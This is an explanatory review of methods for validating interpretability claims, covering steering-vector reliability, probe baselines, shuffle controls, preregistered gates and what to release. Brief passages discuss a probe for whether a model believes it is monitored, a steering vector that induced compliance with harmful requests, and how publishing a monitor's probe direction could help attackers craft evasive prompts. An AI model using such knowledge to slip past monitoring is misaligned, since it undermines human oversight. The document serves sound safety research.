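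Sample size may explain some of the failures at the 1-point limit, because the rule uses the lower end of the confidence interval. If steering changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends below −1 point.

A steering vector that passes three benchmarks can also damage abilities they don't test. Under the 3-point budget, perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points. The maths test used only 64 questions, so 42 of the 56 individual confidence intervals included zero, but the average loss was more than three times the budget.

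### Averages that hide failures

Suppose a vector has these effects on the margin for five questions. A positive margin means the model chooses the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Question | Margin without steering | Margin with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.0 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

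The average change is +1.2, and the model now shows the behaviour on four questions instead of three. But two of the five margins moved the wrong way, and on question 5 the vector removed the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found such reversals in all 40 datasets they studied. For several behaviours, steering moved nearly half the inputs the wrong way. The question format was part of the cause. Although the researchers had balanced the answer letters, some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A, and others when it was B. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy to steer in a Qwen model, so success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

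The vectors usually still worked when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. That limits their value, because developers often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from seven kinds of prompt, which combined prefilled answers, instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven kinds of prompt worked on average, and none was clearly best. But depending on the kind of prompt, steering moved 29% to 43%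 of test inputs the wrong way. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others, and the correlation across datasets exceeded 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Braun concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour. Correlations across individual inputs were much weaker and sometimes negative, so two vectors with the same average effect can fail on different inputs, which only per-input results would show.

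The share of inputs that move in the wrong direction doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a change of −0.01 counts as much as a change of −3. A share near 50% may mean that steering did nothing, because a vector with no consistent effect would move about half of the inputs each way. But some failures were real reversals, because in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets the inputs formed two clusters, and steering moved one in the wrong direction.

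### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun also found two properties of the training activations that predicted success. One is how closely the individual differences align with their mean. Suppose two questions about one behaviour give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If two questions about another behaviour give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and each cosine similarity is only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but the second two point in directions far from their mean.

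The other property is d′, the distance between the two classes' means along the steering direction, measured in standard deviations. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both correlated with larger effects and fewer inputs that shifted in the wrong direction. Researchers can compute both before steering, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ to reduce the number of layers and strengths to try. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis and adds measures of the shape of the activation distributions. Braun's evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions in one model, so these measures are better for choosing what to test first than for replacing the test.

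Raju (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *The Geometric Canary*, that geometric stability predicts with near-perfect accuracy how steerable a model is. The version of stability that succeeded measures how closely the distances between texts' embeddings match the texts' labels, and it is high when texts with the same label lie close together. Across 35 to 69 embedding models and three tasks, its rank correlation with steerability was 0.89 to 0.97.

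In these steering experiments, however, Raju trained a probe on sentence embeddings, shifted the embeddings along the probe's own direction, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. No model generated any text. Adding a probe's direction always changes that probe's score, whatever effect it would have on a language model's output. If the shift moves every score to the same side of the threshold, the probe gives every text the same label, and its accuracy on two equally large classes falls to 50%. The drop is the original accuracy minus 50 percentage points, so a model counts as steerable if the probe can easily separate the classes in its embeddings.

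Raju's other results fit this explanation. The Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of class separation, predicted the drop almost as well as stability did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. Stability still had a partial correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 after Raju controlled for two measures of separation, so it adds some information about the probe. A version of stability that ignores the labels had a correlation of only about 0.10 on real film reviews. On the hardest task, the probe's direction lowered accuracy only 1.3 times as much as random directions did. The study therefore supports a claim about how probes respond to shifted embeddings. Researchers would have to repeat it with generated text to support a claim about steering language models.

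### From multiple choice to free text

A steering vector that changes a model's choice between answers A and B may have no effect when the model writes freely. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested free-text responses using the vectors and strengths that had worked on multiple-choice questions. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
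|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. The refusal vector could lower refusals but not raise them, and the hallucination score rose slightly when steered in either direction. A vector built at the position of an answer letter may partly encode the choice of a letter, which has no role in free text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* notes that an earlier study also found limited transfer to free text but did not build its vectors from free-text responses.

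Steering can also stop a model from finishing its response. The free-text experiment excluded 12 of its 288 sets of responses (4%) because a response in each set was still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which answered 24 prompts per behaviour. Steering against refusal caused seven of these failures, or 29% of the prompts in that condition. Reporting only the average score of the remaining responses would make this vector look much safer than it is.

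The judge is another source of error. Suppose the goal is to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. A strong vector may produce the bridge's name over and over, and a judge that looks only for the concept would give the response full marks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, address this by asking a judge for three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). They combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

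S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any of the three is zero. A response with the scores 2, 0 and 2 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0, so incoherent or irrelevant text can't count as a success.

This formula helps only if the judge's individual scores are right. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The judge's macro-F1, an average of its accuracy over the categories, was 0.56, well below the 0.80 the researchers had required in advance. They based their main conclusions only on the human ratings. *How Far Can You Steer?* did not compare its judge with human raters, so its free-text scores are less certain than its multiple-choice results.

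### Steering compared with prompting

A developer could also ask for the behaviour in the prompt. *AxBench* compares prompting with steering on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the 72 that contained the concept, and the other 72 were ordinary responses from the Gemma model. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and scored the result on five others.

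Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that change activations, only a method that Wu and colleagues introduced came close. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts but did not match prompting at steering. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-of-means vectors on both tasks.

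In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark when they used supervision to select and label the features. The poor original result was therefore partly due to how the features had been chosen. But supervision requires labelled data, and a main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they find features without it. The improvement also doesn't overturn the main result of *AxBench*, that prompting outperformed fine-tuning.

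The concepts in *AxBench* favour prompting to some extent, because a model that follows instructions can easily mention a bridge when asked but may not become more honest on request. The benchmark is strong evidence that any steering study should include prompting as a baseline, but weaker evidence about traits that a model can't adopt simply by following an instruction.

### Controls that are harder to beat

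Random directions of equal length are a common but weak control for steering, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector and to most of the directions that matter for behaviour. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to different degrees. When Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B follow the facts instead of agreeing with the user, they therefore adjusted the strength of every control until it changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did.

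None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the real vector, although their average effect was 26.5% as large. The researchers then built 320 vectors from the original pairs of examples, but gave each pair's difference a random sign, as Noël did for the content-free floor. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, which gave an adjusted p-value of 0.016. The real vector failed the test because the researchers had set the limit at 0.01.

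This failure doesn't prove that the effect was unspecific, because randomly flipping the signs doesn't always remove the original direction. If every pair's difference lay along one line, any combination of signs would give a vector on that same line. In this experiment, a quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were all above 0.80. Using more pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because how much of the original direction remains depends on how closely the individual differences align. The same problem could raise Noël's floors. They are based on the AUROC's absolute distance from 0.5, so a direction opposite to the original also scores high. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend reporting the cosine similarities between the controls and the real vector.

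Vectors built for other purposes avoid this problem. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the right behaviour with a function vector, which averages the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts with correct examples. In the table, 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's activations at every later layer. All the vectors for a given model have the same length.

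| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for this task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Mean difference between correct and shuffled prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

A researcher who used only the random control would have concluded that both function vectors were specific to their tasks. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, which removes the evidence for specificity, although the confidence intervals overlap and the other vector wasn't clearly better. In Llama, no other vector worked nearly as well. Shih and colleagues tested one task in each model, chosen because steering worked well on it, so the experiment can't show how common either pattern is.

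### Side effects on related behaviour

A vector can also beat every control and still change something broader than intended. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested vectors against sycophancy in two models, using 64 facts. Each prompt had one version in which the user stated a wrong answer and another in which the user was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report. But in three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right. Those vectors may have made the model disagree with the user regardless of the facts.

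Qwen3-14B was the exception when scored on its choice between complete answers. When human raters judged free text instead, its vector raised the rate of correct facts by only 1.6 percentage points when the user was wrong. The vector for the other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, raised that rate by 17.2 points and did no harm when the user was right. The two tests therefore led to opposite conclusions about which vector worked.

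A steering vector computed as a difference of means can have side effects because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between individual examples to split a vector into its components. A vector for unsafe responses contained components related to refusal, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

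The angle between two behaviours' vectors poorly predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports 1,176 tests in which the researcher steered one behaviour and measured another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect on the measured behaviour. The correlation fell to 0.04 when the researcher compared absolute values. Researchers therefore have to measure the other behaviours directly.

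### Must a good reading direction be a good steering direction?

A short calculation explains why the two can differ. Let g be the gradient of a behaviour score with respect to the activation, so that g records how strongly the later layers respond to a small change in each coordinate. Adding a small multiple of v changes the behaviour score by approximately

α g·v

How well v works as a probe depends on where the two classes of activations lie and how much they spread, not on g. A direction can therefore separate the classes perfectly while g·v is close to zero. Conversely, a direction that raises the logit of "Yes" can make a model agree more often even if the activations along it carry no information about whether the model was going to agree.

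The experiments are consistent with this. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, Braun found that the two classes overlapped along the difference of means but were almost completely separated along a direction fitted by logistic regression. The model's activations therefore distinguished the two answers, even though the steering vector had little reliable effect. Braun did not steer along the logistic regression direction, so a better vector may exist for those behaviours.

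Shih and colleagues tested this more directly by steering with the mean difference between correct and shuffled prompts, which is the direction a difference-of-means probe would read. In Qwen it steered as well as the function vector, but in Llama its effect was 0.085, with a confidence interval that included zero. Good steering is also weak evidence about what the model normally represents. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Shortening them to that typical length reduced their effects to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama.

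## What should be tested and reported before publication?

Interpretability research has no widely enforced standard for which tests a paper must include. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give an example of the harm this can do. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third study showed that both were partly right but that their methods had made them incomparable. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. One way to reduce that risk is to start from the paper's claim and choose tests that could disprove it.

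### Writing the claim first

The claim "the model represents fraud" is too vague to disprove. A testable version specifies the model revision, the layer, the kind of prompts and a number that would count as failure. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, part of an online framework for judging claims about networks' internals, recommends writing this definition before choosing any instruments. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further and requires researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, then check it on models they have not yet examined.

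| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property at this layer | Held-out score with related prompts kept together, plus label shuffles that repeat every choice | The score falls within the range of the shuffles |
| The model's processing made the property readable | Margins over a text-only classifier, the embedding layer and an untrained network | Any of these baselines does as well |
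| The probe reads the concept and not the wording | Prompts that pair alarming words with harmless requests, and plain words with harmful ones | Scores follow the words |
| The result would replicate | Refits on resampled data, several framings, and a dataset from other authors | Refits rank the same prompts differently, or the new dataset brings the score near chance |
| One model has more of the property than another | Many framings and a content-free floor for each model | The order of the models depends on the framing |
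| The probe survives updates | Frozen and refitted probes on each new version, at the threshold in use | The frozen probe misses more than the stated limit |
| The model uses the direction | Ablation with matched control directions, and a probe refitted afterwards | The controls change behaviour as much |
| A vector steers the behaviour | Free-text results for each input, related behaviours, and a prompting baseline | Control vectors work as well, or related behaviour changes too |

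Strong evidence in one row cannot make up for a failure in another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a 2026 study of attention heads, points out that showing a component is necessary for a behaviour doesn't reveal what information the component carries.

### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests that could end the project should come first:

1. Write the claim, the prompts and model versions it covers, and the result that would defeat it.
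2. Split the data by scenario, template and source. Fix the rules for choosing the layer, token position, penalty and threshold, using only the training data.
3. Check the recording by printing the tokens at the positions the probe reads.
4. Compare the probe with a text-only classifier, the embedding layer and shuffled labels. Add an untrained network if the claim credits the model's training.
5. Refit the probe with new seeds and resampled groups of prompts.
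6. Change the framing, then test the unchanged probe on matched prompts and on another team's dataset.
7. Test later model versions if the claim covers them.
8. Ablate or steer only if the claim is causal.

Researchers can first run steps 4 and 5 using cross-validation within the training data. They can then reject a probe that performs worse than a word-count classifier before using the test set.

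The baselines need as much care as the probe. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) recommends fitting and selecting both the probe and the baseline by the score the paper will report. The researchers originally chose checkpoints for their neural-network probe by accuracy but reported log loss, so they had to repeat the analysis.

For causal claims, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) demonstrates a good way to keep the test data out of the design. Each item is assigned to a development, selection or test set by a hash, a fixed number computed from the item's identity. Eftekharizadeh builds the method on the development set, uses the selection set to fix the layer and other choices, and analyses the test set once. The layer must not be chosen because the intervention works best there. If prompts share scenarios, the hash should use the scenario's name so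 that related prompts stay in the same set.

Eftekharizadeh's experiments also show why the choice of control direction matters. Adding a sentence that named a wrong option as an expert's answer made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The experiments tested whether the models used this cue again when explaining their answers. In the strongest case, intervening along a direction that recovered the cue had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the cue, but readers who saw only the random control would have attributed it to the cue.

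A paper that makes a causal claim should also state the assumptions its intervention needs to support that claim. For an ablation, one such assumption is that the edited activations stay within the range the model normally produces. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions. It asks researchers to list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

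### Preregistered gates and a recording bug

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) followed a protocol of this kind in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how early in a network a probe can predict whether a model will answer a question inconsistently. They first committed their hypotheses and pass rules to a version-controlled file, then tested five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of questions, for a total of 30 combinations, or cells.

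A cell passed the probe gate if, at some depth, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.65 and beat 20 label shuffles and a text-only classifier. A probe on the embedding of the last prompt token also had to score 0.50 ± 0.10, since that embedding should carry no information about the question. Ghosh and colleagues dropped one cell, from the base model, because it scored 0.634 on this control. The base model received raw text instead of a chat template. If its prompts ended in different tokens, the last embedding could have carried information about the question.

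An earlier version of the code had a more serious fault. It was supposed to record activations only while the model read the prompt, but it kept recording while the model wrote its answer. A probe trained on those activations could have appeared to predict the answer when its input included part of the answer. No split of the data would have revealed this, because the fault affected both training and test examples. Ghosh and colleagues corrected the code and added an automatic test for the fault. Another simple test is to record the prompt's activations with and without generating an answer afterwards and confirm that they match.

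A gate should test the same layer and score as the claim it supports. Ghosh and colleagues defined a probe's onset as the first depth where its AUROC reached 0.65, but a probe could pass the gate by beating the text-only classifier at any depth. At the onset, the probe failed to beat that classifier in 12 of the 24 cells that passed, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. The early onsets for recall are therefore weak evidence that the model had computed anything by that point.

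The preregistered comparison of onsets was also fragile. The onset for reasoning questions came 13.6 percentage points of depth later than for recall, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but a permutation test gave p = 0.052. The study had measured only five depths. A second run with 21 depths gave a difference of 21.3 points and p = 0.004. Ghosh and colleagues label this run throughout as a follow-up designed after they had seen the first result, so readers can give its p-value less weight than a preregistered one.

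### SIEVE and its positive control

An independent researcher's 2026 forum post presents SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine), which tests whether a finished probe beats a text baseline on held-out data, whether adding its direction produces the behaviour, and whether ablating that direction reduces it. If evidence is missing, SIEVE returns "insufficient" rather than a pass or a fail.

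The post's main example is a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the researcher deleted one tag from the prompt, but hardly changed when a random span of the same length was deleted. The researcher concludes that the probe read the tag. However, the tag was also how the model could learn that it was being monitored, so a probe that read the model's belief should fail this test too. A better test would convey the same information in different words, and include the tag in prompts where it doesn't indicate monitoring.

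To check that SIEVE doesn't reject everything, the researcher also ran it on the refusal direction as a positive control. The direction's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Ablating it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction lowered them by 2 points. Adding it raised refusals to 98%, far above every control. But subtracting it changed refusals by 18 points, compared with 17 for an unrelated direction, so the refusal direction did not receive SIEVE's highest verdict.

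This shows that SIEVE can identify at least one direction with a known causal role, but one positive control and one suspect probe are too few to estimate its error rate. SIEVE also can't detect whether a researcher chose the layer using the test data. According to the post, the refusal layer it used was the best of five on the reported metric.

### The mechanistic-validity framework

Mechanistic Validity organises existing tests instead of adding new ones. Its 27 criteria fall into five groups, which cover the definition of the concept, causal evidence, generalisation, measurement and interpretation. Each claim receives one of five verdicts, from "Proposed" to "Validated", or a separate verdict of "underdetermined" or "disconfirmed". Under the rules in its *Verdicts*, the weakest group of evidence limits the verdict, so a strong ablation result can't compensate for an unreliable measurement.

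Mechanistic Validity, in its *Case Study* of probing, keeps a probe at "Proposed", the lowest level, unless it is accompanied by an intervention. This is reasonable for the claims the framework addresses, that part of a model carries out a particular computation. But it is a poor way to judge a monitor, because a probe for harmful requests would stay at the lowest level even if it kept detecting them in new traffic and after several updates.

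The Mechanistic Validity framework's *How to Audit a Claim* gives widely useful advice on wording. It matches verbs to the strength of the evidence, so "predicts" requires less evidence than "encodes", and "encodes" less than "mediates". It also requires researchers to state the model, prompts, seeds and checkpoint they used, and any dimensions they did not test. Replacing "the model represents" with "a linear probe can decode" is often enough to correct an overstated claim in a probing paper.

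### Which thresholds have a reason behind them?

A fixed AUROC threshold is easier to reach by chance when the sample is small. With 50 examples of each class, as in Ghosh and colleagues' full cells, an uninformative direction's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058, so 0.65 is 2.6 standard deviations above chance. One of their cells had only 16 examples. If these were split evenly between the classes, the standard deviation was 0.149, and an uninformative direction would reach 0.65 at any given layer about one time in six. The probe in that cell scored 0.708 on those 16 examples but 0.33 on the 12 test examples, and Ghosh and colleagues advise treating it as noise.

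*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem with models of brain recordings. A probe for distinguishing two forms of dementia scored 0.670, which would have passed a threshold of 0.65. But probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099.

Comparing a probe with shuffles has a firmer basis. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the p-value formula given earlier for shuffled labels is exact under stated conditions. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that software that omits the formula's added 1s understates the p-value by about one divided by the number of shuffles. A probe that beats all 20 shuffles just meets the 0.05 limit for one planned test, but among 28 cells with no signal, about 1.3 would pass by chance. Dividing the limit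 by 28 to correct for this would require at least 559 shuffles per cell.

Shuffling the labels can also account for the choice of layer. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen content, compares the best score among 64 combinations with the best score in each of 200 shuffles. It shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe can't pass just by detecting prompt length. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.005, which means that no shuffle reached the real score. The study warns against treating this minimum as a precise estimate.

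| Threshold | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AUROC of at least 0.65 | Convention, and too lenient for small test sets |
| Better than all of 20 shuffles | Exact p of 0.048 for one planned test |
| Better than the text-only classifier | A clear reason, but the margin needs a confidence interval |
| Embedding control at 0.50 ± 0.10 | Chance justifies the centre, while the width is a convention |
| Best of 64 scores against the best of 64 in each shuffle | Corrects for choosing the best score |
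| Reliability of at least 0.7 | Convention from psychological testing |
| Selectivity above 0.3 | No reason given |

The last two thresholds come from the Mechanistic Validity framework. Its *Measurement Theory* describes the reliability threshold as conventional. Its *Linear Probe* treats selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of "genuine structure", but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo, with a selectivity of 0.26, would fall short. Its *Criteria* also list an AUROC of at least 0.85 without explaining the number. That threshold applies to finding the components of a circuit, so it shouldn't be used for probes that classify prompts.

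A conventional threshold can still be useful if researchers fix it in advance, because this prevents them from picking one that the results happen to pass. Where possible, they should base the threshold on how much harm errors would do.

### One probe from claim to publication

Suppose a team builds a probe to detect requests for help with fraud. The numbers in this example are invented. The team has 1,200 prompts from 60 scenarios, half of them fraudulent. It trains on 40 scenarios and keeps 20 for testing, which gives 200 test prompts in each class.

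Before opening the test set, the team writes down its claim that a linear probe on one revision of an 8-billion-parameter model detects fraudulent intent and not just the vocabulary of fraud, works on prompts from other authors, and still works after the next fine-tuning update. The claim isn't causal, so the team doesn't plan an ablation. It chooses the layer by cross-validation and sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts trigger the alarm.

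| Check | Limit set in advance | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 shuffles, repeating the layer choice | p at most 0.05 | Probe 0.94, best shuffle 0.58, p = 0.005 | Yes |
| Text-only classifier | 95% interval for the margin above 0.05 | Text 0.84, margin 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | Yes |
| 20 refits on resampled scenarios | Lowest AUROC at least 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.95 | Yes |
| Four different system prompts | Lowest AUROC at least 0.85 | 0.89 to 0.94 | Yes |
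| Another team's dataset | AUROC at least 0.80 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 150 matched pairs | At most 15% of legitimate requests flagged | 41% flagged | No |
| Frozen probe after the update | Detection falls by at most 5 points | 71% before, 67% after | Yes |

In one matched pair, one user asks how to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords, and another asks how to teach staff to spot such an email. The probe flags 64% of the fraudulent requests in these pairs and 41% of the legitimate ones. Its AUROC is 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the text-only classifier, so it probably uses information beyond word counts. But 41% is far above the team's 15% limit, which the team based on how many wrongly flagged requests its reviewers could handle.

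The team can claim that, at this layer of the tested revisions, a linear probe separates fraudulent requests from ordinary ones better than a word-based classifier does, including on one outside dataset and after one update. It can't make the broader claim that the probe detects fraudulent intent. The abstract should say that the probe often flags legitimate requests about fraud, because someone who deploys it will encounter such requests.

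The team could add the matched pairs to the training data and try again. Those pairs would then no longer work as a test, so the team would have to write new ones from new scenarios and report both attempts. It shouldn't raise the limit to 45% or replace the pairs with easier ones.

An earlier version of Noël's work advised researchers to exclude the first and last layers when picking the best score. Noël had chosen that rule because of the results it produced, and so tested it again on new framings in a preregistered test. The estimated effect on reliability ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the advice.

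### What to release

Another researcher should be able to recompute the score without guessing how the original code worked.

| Release | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Prompts, labels and group assignments | Look for leaks and related prompts on both sides of the split |
| The exact rendered text and token IDs | Reproduce chat templates, spaces and line breaks |
| Token positions and the averaging rule | Read the same activations |
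| The layer rule and the score at every layer | See how much the choice of layer mattered |
| Scores for every seed and framing, prompt by prompt | Measure disagreement that an average would hide |
| Model revision, number format and batch size | Run the same model under the same conditions |
| Direction vectors, offset, standardisation values and threshold | Apply the original probe unchanged |
| Every null score, with the code and seeds | Test a different statistic without repeating the experiment |

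A p-value alone isn't enough for the last row. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), a plan for detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions, commits to releasing the full permutation results. The planned release also includes cached activations and fitted probe weights.

Licences can prevent researchers from releasing prompts. Noël could not redistribute the benchmark's text and instead named the public source and pinned each model's revision. A company may have good reason to withhold the direction that a working monitor uses, since attackers could use it to design prompts that evade detection. It could still publish the rules, the null scores and the results for each framing.

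Researchers can also introduce errors when they copy results into a paper. Noël used a script to insert every number from a saved results file, and the paper would not compile if a value was missing.

### The full set and a minimum set

Most of these checks take little compute. Saving one activation from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B for 1,200 prompts takes about 0.3 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A team can then run the shuffles, refits and layer comparisons without running the language model again. New framings, datasets and model versions require new runs, but Noël's main experiments, with 36 pairs of framings and ten small models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

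Ablation and steering take more work because the model has to generate text and someone has to score it. Good matched prompts also take time to write. A small team with one model could reasonably start with a grouped split, a layer chosen on training data, a text-only classifier, 199 shuffles, 20 refits, one outside dataset and 100 matched pairs. If the team can add only one check to an ordinary held-out score, the text-only classifier is probably the best choice, because it is quick to train and has undermined many of the claims examined so far.

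A team that runs only the smaller set of tests can claim less. It shouldn't compare models if it tests only one framing, or promise that the probe will still work after an update if it tests only one revision. It also shouldn't say that the model uses the direction. The framework rightly requires researchers to name every skipped step, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a test passed or was never run.

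### Reporting negative results

A failed test can mean that the effect is absent or that the experiment couldn't detect it. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports a failed causal control as "not established" for the intervention, layer and strength tested.

A positive control helps to show whether a negative result means that the content is absent or that the method cannot detect it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a direction lay within a subspace built from moral content. At the token just before the model's response, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold set by random directions. Because the method failed to recognise directions known to carry moral content, a low score for any other direction at that position could not show that such content was absent.

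Researchers should calculate in advance the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. With 100 examples of each class, an uninformative direction's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.55 would often be indistinguishable from chance, so a score near 0.5 would rule out a strong signal but not a weak one. To claim that two probes perform equally well, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs that lies entirely within a range declared negligible beforehand, because a p-value above 0.05 could also mean that the test had too few examples to detect a difference.

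*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports such results in a useful format. A table marks each analysis as preregistered, as governed by a rule written before the run, as exploratory or as a pilot. One preregistered test found an improvement of 6.4 points where the rule required 8.25, and the paper records the result as "unclear". Another is marked "unscorable" because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

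Ghosh and colleagues make the same distinction. They falsified two of their five hypotheses, found partial support for one, found no support for another and left one untested. The untested hypothesis compared a base model's stated confidence with its chat version's, but the base model used almost only two of the five labels. This left no usable examples, so their code skipped the test instead of reporting a misleading rate of 0%.

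Failed replications, partial results and corrections are hard to find when they appear only in forum threads or private messages. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could attach them to the original claim. Until such a platform exists, a paper's appendix and code repository are the natural place to report every probe the team tried, including those that failed before the team opened the test set.
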